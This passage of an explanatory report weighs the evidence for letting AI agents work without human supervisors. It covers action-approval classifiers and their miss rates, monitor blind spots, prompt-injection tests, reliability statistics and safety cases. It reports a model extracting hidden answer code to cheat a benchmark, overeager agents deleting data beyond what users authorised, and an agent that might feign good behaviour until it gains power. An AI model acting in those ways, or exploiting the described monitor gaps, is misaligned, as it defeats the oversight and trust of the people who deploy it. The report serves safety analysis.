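**A second model** can check whether the company's request covers the proposed command. It can handle situations that no rule was written for. However, it may make the same mistake as the agent, because the name orders_copy suggests a spare.

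**Rollback** restores the earlier state. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of orders, and the shop stays offline until a person or a monitoring system notices. The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't alter or delete it. It would be safer for the server to keep deleted databases for a week before erasing them. Anthropic applies a similar principle in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, partly because people can inspect the changes through version control.

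| Layer | Supervisor's job it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Approves or refuses whole classes of action in advance | Tell a good deletion from a bad one |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage in advance, so that fewer actions need approval | Protect things the agent must reach to do its task |
| Fixed rules | Approve or refuse each action on stated conditions | Deal with a danger nobody foresaw |
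| Second model | Approves or refuses each action in light of the request, and can watch the run | Guarantee its answer, or know what the owner left unsaid |
| Rollback | Corrects a mistake afterwards | Notice the mistake, or recall data that has left the system |

No layer sets the task or can answer questions about it. A supervised agent that can't determine whether orders_copy is still in use can ask someone at the company, who may remember the repair. An unattended agent has to find the answer in the records or leave the database alone.

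Software can also stop a run, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent damage. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a system that OpenAI uses to halt models across its research infrastructure. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it recovers. A monitor can order a halt without waiting for a person, and the model stops within 35 seconds of the decision. That is quick for a training run that lasts days, but an agent can delete a database in less than a second.

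OpenAI also monitors some customers' agents for signs that they have misread their instructions. Its *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. The company still advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

### What fixed rules can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed rules of this kind symbolic guardrails. Training the agent or adding a second model makes a bad action less likely, but a correctly written rule can make it impossible. A developer needs a precise requirement to write such a rule, so Hong and colleagues examined 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security, published up to March 2026, to find out how many state precise requirements.

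| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety or security | 49 | 61% |
| A general goal, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, with the key term unexplained | 19 | 24% |
| Rules precise enough to check | 7 | 9% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

Most benchmarks require agents to follow common sense, but their designers disagree about what that means. One benchmark classifies an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user meant. Hong and colleagues object that rigid obedience may be the safer choice when an agent updates medical records. In a benchmark for sales software, no fixed rule could produce the correct responses to two nearly identical questions about a potential customer, because the agent is supposed to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other.

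Of the seven benchmarks with precise rules, two set rules only for individual tasks. The other five test agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools. Hong and colleagues studied two of these five benchmarks, one for an airline booking agent and one for an in-car voice assistant. They added a medical records assistant and had language models generate a policy for it. They then judged which requirements ordinary code could enforce.

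| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The most common type checks the details of a tool call before it runs, for example by confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other five requirements, all medical, needed more elaborate methods that track the order of events or how information moves.

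The 74% applies only to policies that are already precise, and few benchmarks have such policies. One of the simple checks is asking the user for confirmation, which works when the agent is talking to an airline customer but not when it runs with nobody present. Checks on the details of tool calls need no human, and they are enough on their own to enforce about two thirds of the enforceable requirements.

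Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information, some fixed procedures or anything that takes common sense. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A check that looked for the word "compensation" would reject a customer who asked for "something for my trouble".

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. Both versions had the full policy in their instructions.

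| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails guaranteed zero violations because the code rejected every call that broke one of its rules. The more informative result is that completion rates rose, contrary to the common objection that guardrails stop agents from finishing their work. Blocked agents received a message naming the rule they had broken, and often found an acceptable way to finish.

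The gains for the airline agent could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks. The medical gain depends on which design is used for comparison. An earlier design with two general-purpose tools completed 64% of tasks, which is not significantly below 67%.

Writing the rules takes expertise. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical requirements out of the experiment because specifying them required medical knowledge they lacked, such as the correct dosage units for each drug. Rules for a general-purpose agent are harder to write because nobody can list everything it might do. The airline's agent needs a few dozen rules, but an agent with a programmer's full access to a computer could delete a database in ways its owner never considered.

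### Models that approve other models' actions

Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review setting in OpenAI's Codex both use a second model to approve or refuse actions. Auto mode's classifier checks web requests and most other actions, but not file reading or edits within the project. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which examines only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, but after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would not be there to answer in an unattended run.

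The two reviewers receive different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic says this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. But the classifier also misses useful facts, such as a server log showing that the shop uses orders_copy. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer receives relevant tool results and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

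The table gives the published error rates. An "overeager" action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| System | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not tested |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% | not given |
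| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | not given |
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions, and real requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% | about 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | not given |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The company that owns orders_copy also asked for a clean-up, so it is most likely to lose the database through this kind of error.

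The miss rate can be much higher when consent is unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios in which an agent had to clear out files, cancel jobs or restart services. The testers varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). A Claude model first judged which actions went too far, with some human checking, and other judges might have classified them differently. Even so, the result suggests that the 17% miss rate doesn't apply to vague requests.

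Automated checks have done better than people at blocking plainly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused far fewer. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share to only 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

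Neither company presents its reviewer as a full replacement for a careful person. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than skipping approval but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. It still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Auto-review's score on prompt injections falls from 99.3% to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the missed cases too minor to block.

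### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them
- the monitor raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.94%) are correct.

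If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of these that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 1 harmless action in 10,500. The table applies the formula to auto mode's published error rates, again assuming that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Auto mode first runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it.

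| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged, per million actions | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2.0% |

The second stage sorts the alarms, which a person might otherwise do. It removes 95% of the false alarms but also about ten of the 93 correct ones.

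A person who spent a minute on each of the 10,094 alarms in the first example would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to find the 95 harmful actions. That is a lot of work, but possible. In an unattended run, software has to respond to each alarm immediately, with no person to check whether it is one of the few correct ones.

If the software ended the run at every alarm, it would stop many harmless runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate per action, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of 1,000 actions almost certainly has one. Even at auto mode's 0.4% rate, a harmless run of 1,000 actions would have a 98% chance of ending early.

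Both companies therefore have the software refuse the action and let the agent try something safer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake does. In the first example, the monitor blocks about 105 harmless actions for every harmful one. Those wrong refusals are worth it if each costs a few cents of extra computing and the harmful action would have deleted a database, but not if each ruins a night's work.

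An agent whose actions are repeatedly refused may be doing something dangerous, so both systems also limit the number of refusals. When no user is available, Claude Code ends the process after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the total limit could end a harmless run after about 5,000 tool calls. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long run.

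OpenAI also monitors its most capable models in several stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, accepting some false alarms. Another model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the most suspicious cases before response teams step in. OpenAI's internal Codex traffic and its reinforcement learning runs for frontier models go straight to the reviewing model.

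OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the detectors for further review, to find cases they missed. This is a sound precaution, but it is slow to reveal a problem when harms are rare. If the detectors missed 5 harmful actions in every million, a 5% sample would include only about one of them for every 4 million actions.

These calculations also assume that the monitor covers every agent. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR reported finding gaps in the system's coverage and other flaws in October 2026. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

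The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and harmful actions probably cluster in a few runs, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that reviews a whole run has more chances to detect a problem than one that checks each action separately. In one of OpenAI's harder tests, Auto-review would have refused at least one action in 96% of the harmful runs.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the most direct threat to unattended agents, because their work includes reading text from strangers. Syed and colleagues trace it to a basic weakness of current language models, which don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. For example, a customer service agent might read a complaint about a late parcel and find in it an instruction to delete the customer's payment history. A human supervisor would probably question the deletion because it has nothing to do with the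 parcel. Without a supervisor, protection depends on the model's training and the automated checks.

Auto mode has two defences against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A detector scans web pages, files and other tool results, and adds a warning to anything that resembles an attack. A classifier then compares the agent's next action with what the user asked for. The classifier never receives the text containing the hidden instruction, so the instruction can't mislead it directly.

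In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the success rates.

| Product and model | With automated approval | Without automated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
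| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so most of their protection came from the models themselves. Auto-review helped GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting successful attacks by about 69%. That is much less than the 99.3% of injections it caught in OpenAI's own test, which used different attacks.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were repeats of 72 scenarios, so the limit could be as high as 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who targeted the newer models might do better. The testers did not test either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

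Results also vary greatly between tests, and AgentDojo's injections succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6. Syed and colleagues caution that defences work at different layers and that their scores are not directly comparable. An owner therefore can't rank two defences by comparing one company's success rate with another's.

Some researchers try to design systems that prevent prompt injection. Hong and colleagues describe CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from the data it reads. The user's request determines the steps, so a complaint the agent reads later can supply details such as an order number but can't add a step that deletes data. Another system, FIDES, tracks which information is confidential and which comes from an untrusted source, so code can block tool calls that combine them dangerously.

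These designs suit tasks with predictable steps. They are harder to apply when the agent must get its instructions from what it reads, as when a user asks it to do what a colleague's email says. Keeping the plan separate from the data also doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. A forged invoice could still supply the wrong account number for a payment the user requested.

### When several layers fail together

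Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If both missed the same actions, the second would add nothing. Safeguards that rely on the same evidence are more likely to fail together. For example, the agent and a second model may both misread the name orders_copy, but a rule based on recent queries doesn't depend on the name, and neither does a backup.

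OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly concludes from the attack on Hugging Face that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It relies more on isolation during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access.

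Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes a stronger argument for placing controls at several layers. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, such as its memory, its tools and its connections with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. But a control can prevent harm without detecting its cause. A read-only account stops the agent from deleting a database, whether the attempt results from a forged email, a corrupted memory or the agent's own mistake.

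Chu also sorted 116 papers by layer and by how quickly the threat takes effect, giving 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, such as false information that an agent saves one week and acts on the next. This gap in testing may be narrower, since Li and colleagues' collection includes seven benchmarks on memory attacks. The gap matters most for agents that keep their memory through weeks of unattended work, because a check that examines one session at a time can miss how the problem began.

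## What evidence would justify removing the human supervisor?

A long record of the same agent doing the same job without serious failures could justify removing its supervisor. The more damage a failure could do, the longer the record must be. A firm could build such a record in a few months for a narrow job with a cap on losses. Building one is much harder for a general-purpose agent, whose next task may be unlike anything it has done before. The best precedent is the driverless taxi, whose developers removed the driver from a limited task and then counted crashes over tens of millions of miles.

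### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, independently of one another, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the owner can rule out failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, or more if any of them fail.

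| Failures in the trial | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only just meets the standard, and it has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 runs without a failure. An agent ten times safer has a 74% chance.

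The trial is practical if runs are short. A hundred copies of an agent could finish 30,000 one-hour runs in under two weeks. If each run lasts a week, a thousand copies would need about seven months to finish the same number. Copies that share a model and can affect one another also don't provide independent tests.

Models also change during a long trial. An office that uses an agent 100 times a day needs 300 days to reach 30,000 runs. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, three or four new models would come out before the trial ended. The office could keep the old model, but would miss any safety improvements in the new ones. Mirto and colleagues point out that classical software testing aims to establish correctness before release, whereas the evidence about an agent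 needs renewing, a subject few validation studies cover.

Rare disasters can account for most of the risk even if none appear in the record. An agent might waste $5,000 in one run per 1,000 and lose $5 million in one run per 100,000. The small failures would cost an average of $5 per run, and the disasters $50. Yet a trial of 30,000 runs would have a 74% chance of containing no disaster, so the owner would probably see only the small failures.

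Unrepresentative tests cause a similar problem. If an agent correctly handles 30,000 invoices, 30 of them forged, the bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate applies only to that mixture. For forged invoices alone, 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%. A criminal who learns how the agent works can send it only forgeries. Benchmarks don't easily solve this, because a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another, and some models behave better when they recognise a test.

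### Average success and reliability

Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can differ in how predictable their failures are. One may always fail on the same kind of task, such as invoices in a foreign currency, so its owner can send those to a clerk. The other may have a 10% chance of failing at any task. If it does the same job once a day, it has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure.

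An average score does not show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task, but repeated runs do. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. For GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts was below 25% in the retail tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

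METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its average success rate across all tasks would be 50%, and it would succeed in six out of six attempts on about 34% of tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the average would be the same, but it would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks.

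The GPT-5 pattern is better for an owner who can tell in advance which third a task belongs to. But "always" here is based on only a few attempts. METR now runs each task six times, and six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

Mirto and colleagues observe that an agent can take different trajectories from the same starting point, so a validator has to decide how much variation still counts as success. For example, an invoice agent may look up the order before or after it checks the supplier, but it must always check the supplier.

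### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how difficult a task an agent can complete alone. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. Neither measures how long an agent can safely run unattended. A "four-hour task" is one that takes a person four hours, and when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster.

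*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the 50% horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Cotra, who works at METR, reports 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success in early 2026.

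METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models accurately. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added its early estimate for Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

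Cheating on tests adds to the uncertainty about what a model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts, so an owner can't treat a result that partly reflects cheating as evidence that the model can do the job.

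Even an accurate 80% horizon is far from the reliability an unsupervised agent needs. The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows what the curve implies for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of four.

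| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 94 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes |
| 99.99% | 1.6 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Still, the table shows why a long horizon at 50% is little evidence that an agent will do a routine job correctly ten thousand times.

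### Success in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, which is seldom true of office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents complete real research tasks without a person stepping in.

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

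Progress over seven months was fast, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Success varied greatly by task. Agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis, and notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

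That last detail matters most for unattended use. An agent that stops and admits failure wastes some of its owner's time, while one that hands over faulty work as finished can do much more damage. OpenAI's percentages don't separate these two kinds of failure. They also come from a workplace where a researcher is around to notice the difference, and they measure whether agents finished the work rather than whether they did any harm while doing it.

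Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that the 80% horizon in real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Part of the gap from METR's four hours arises because METR times people who are new to the project. An expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster, which alone could reduce four hours to as little as 24 minutes. But OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview, and Naam calculates that projections from benchmarks overstate their 80% horizon in real work by a factor of 33.

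Tests by the research group Epoch AI support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which rank highest on Epoch's general index of capability. A model can therefore rank highest on general capability and still need review to do an ordinary job.

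### What driverless cars show

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by what the human has to do.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects mistakes |
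| 3 | Drives itself under stated conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself under stated conditions, and reaches a safe stop if it can't continue | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's driverless taxis operate at SAE Level 4. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

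This is far stronger evidence than anything available for AI agents, but it has limits. The researchers work for Waymo, although the crash reports come from a public database of reports required by US regulators. The comparison depends on estimating how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. It covers parts of four cities, so it can't show how the cars would do on icy mountain roads.

The record is also too short to compare death rates. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse, which is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Even with no deaths, a record of 56.7 million miles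 would rule out only rates above about 5 deaths per 100 million miles.

A crash rate from driving at SAE Level 2 measures the car and driver together, so it doesn't show how safe the car would be alone. In a car with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, the driver must watch the road and correct the car. A supervised agent's record likewise depends on its reviewer. If an agent's supervised runs end in ten harmful mistakes per 10,000 and its reviewer catches 40% of mistakes, the agent would make about 17 per 10,000 alone. If the reviewer catches 90%, it would make 100. A good record is therefore weaker evidence about the agent when the supervisor is better, unless somebody also records the mistakes the supervisor corrected.

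A Level 4 taxi also has some human support. A Waymo car can request guidance from remote staff in a confusing situation, such as a blocked road. The staff don't drive the car, and it must be able to stop safely without them. An AI agent with someone on call in this way would be less autonomous than one running alone overnight, but it might be a more realistic first step.

General-purpose agents lack most of the conditions that made it possible to measure the safety of driverless taxis. A taxi does one job in a mapped area, while an agent may be asked to book a flight and then reorganise a database. Because an agent's tasks vary so much, its mistakes per tool call are harder to interpret than a taxi's crashes per mile, since the rate combines errors in renaming files with errors in sending payments. Police reports and insurance claims also show how often human drivers crash, but there are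 few comparable records of mistakes in office work, such as deleting the wrong database. An agent that stops halfway through a job may leave things in a worse state, whereas a taxi can usually pull over. Agents are also more exposed to deception than taxis, which few people try to trick into driving somewhere harmful, because they constantly read text from strangers, some of whom have a reason to deceive them.

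### A safety case for an invoice agent

A bounded agent can come closer to the taxi's conditions. Its owner can then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feng and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe its parts as the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold.

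Take a firm that receives 100 invoices a week and wants an agent to pay the small ones alone. An audit of past work found that its clerks paid 0.2% of invoices wrongly and lost $500 each time, an average loss of $1 per invoice.

**Scope.** The agent may pay invoices of up to $500 from existing suppliers, using one version of the model and a fixed set of tools. It leaves all other invoices for a clerk.

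**Main claim.** The agent loses the firm no more than $1 per invoice on average, as the clerks did.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than $500 at a time or $5,000 a day, or pay an account that isn't on file | The bank enforces these limits, and testers failed to get round them | The agent can edit the file of supplier accounts |
| Within these limits, it pays fewer than 0.2% of invoices wrongly | An accountant checked 1,500 consecutive decisions and found no errors | The trial included no duplicate or forged invoices |
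| A mistake can't continue for long | The accountant compares payments with suppliers' statements every week, so at most $25,000 is at risk | The accountant goes on holiday and nobody takes over |
| The evidence still applies | The firm suspends the agent when its model, instructions or tools change, until it passes a new trial | The developer updates the model without telling the firm |

The trial would take 15 weeks, which is feasible. The accountant should check each decision after the agent has committed to it but before any money is paid out, so that the record shows what the agent would have done alone.

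The 1,500 clean decisions only just meet the 0.2% standard, and 0.2% of $500 is exactly $1, which leaves no room for a systematic failure, such as the agent paying every invoice twice for a week. If such a failure cost $25,000 once in ten years, it would add about 50 cents per invoice, and the firm couldn't show from a 15-week trial that it was any rarer. The firm would have to lower the daily limit, reconcile payments more often or run a longer trial.

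Feng and colleagues propose a related document, an autonomy case, which argues that an agent operates at a given autonomy level and no higher. An outside body would test the agent and issue a certificate stating its maximum permitted level. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. The certificate could support a safety case. For example, if an agent reliably consults its user at L3, this helps show it is safe in high-stakes work. The certificate can't replace the safety case, because an agent can stay at its certified level and still make mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

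### Letting permissions grow with the record

Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as its record grows. The firm can use the statistical bound to set the stages. After *n* correct decisions in a row, the agent's error rate is probably below 3/n, so if the firm accepts an expected loss of $1 per invoice, it can set the payment limit at n/3 dollars.

| Correct decisions in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | What the agent may do alone |
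|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Propose payments for a clerk to make |
| 300 | 1% | Pay up to $100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Pay up to $500 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | Pay up to $5,000 |

Permissions should also shrink after a mistake. One wrong payment in 1,500 raises the upper bound to about 0.32%, which lowers the limit to $316. At 100 invoices a week, the $5,000 limit would take nearly three years to reach, and the firm would almost certainly want a newer model before then. The firm has to decide whether any of the old model's record counts toward the new model's limit.

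Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Mirto and colleagues cite final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. An agent's owner could likewise decide in advance that a new model must repeat a fixed set of past cases, then work for a month at the previous payment limit before it gains more freedom.

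A good record at one payment limit is imperfect evidence of how an agent will behave at a higher one. Fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that can pay only $100, so 300 correct small payments may be no evidence of how it would handle a skilled forgery for $5,000. An agent that was deliberately waiting for more power before misbehaving would also build a perfect record first. Raising the limit in stages reduces the losses from these failures, because the agent's first large mistakes happen under the lowest limit that allows them.

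People already give agents more freedom informally, as when experienced Claude Code users stop approving each action. But they seem to rely on their impression of the agent's past performance. The programmers who missed silent defects were confident, which suggests that such impressions can be badly wrong. A written rule for when to give an agent more or less freedom would at least require its owner to count its mistakes.

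### What a formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof avoids the need for thousands of runs by showing mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody has tried. Such proofs can take a lot of expert work. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

A proof covers only the property its designers wrote down. For example, a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It wouldn't show that the programs give correct answers, or that they are safe with larger inputs or several threads.

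The daily limit in the invoice example shows that a correct proof may not prevent overspending. Suppose a program keeps a running total of the day's payments and rejects any payment that would take it above $5,000. The total starts at zero and no accepted payment can take it above the limit, which proves that it never exceeds $5,000. Now suppose the agent has paid $4,800 and records a supplier's $4,000 credit note as a negative payment. The total falls to $800 although no money has come back, so the agent can pay out another $4,000. The total would never have exceeded $5,000, as the proof guaranteed, but $8,800 would have left the account. The designer should have required that the sum of outgoing payments stay within the limit.

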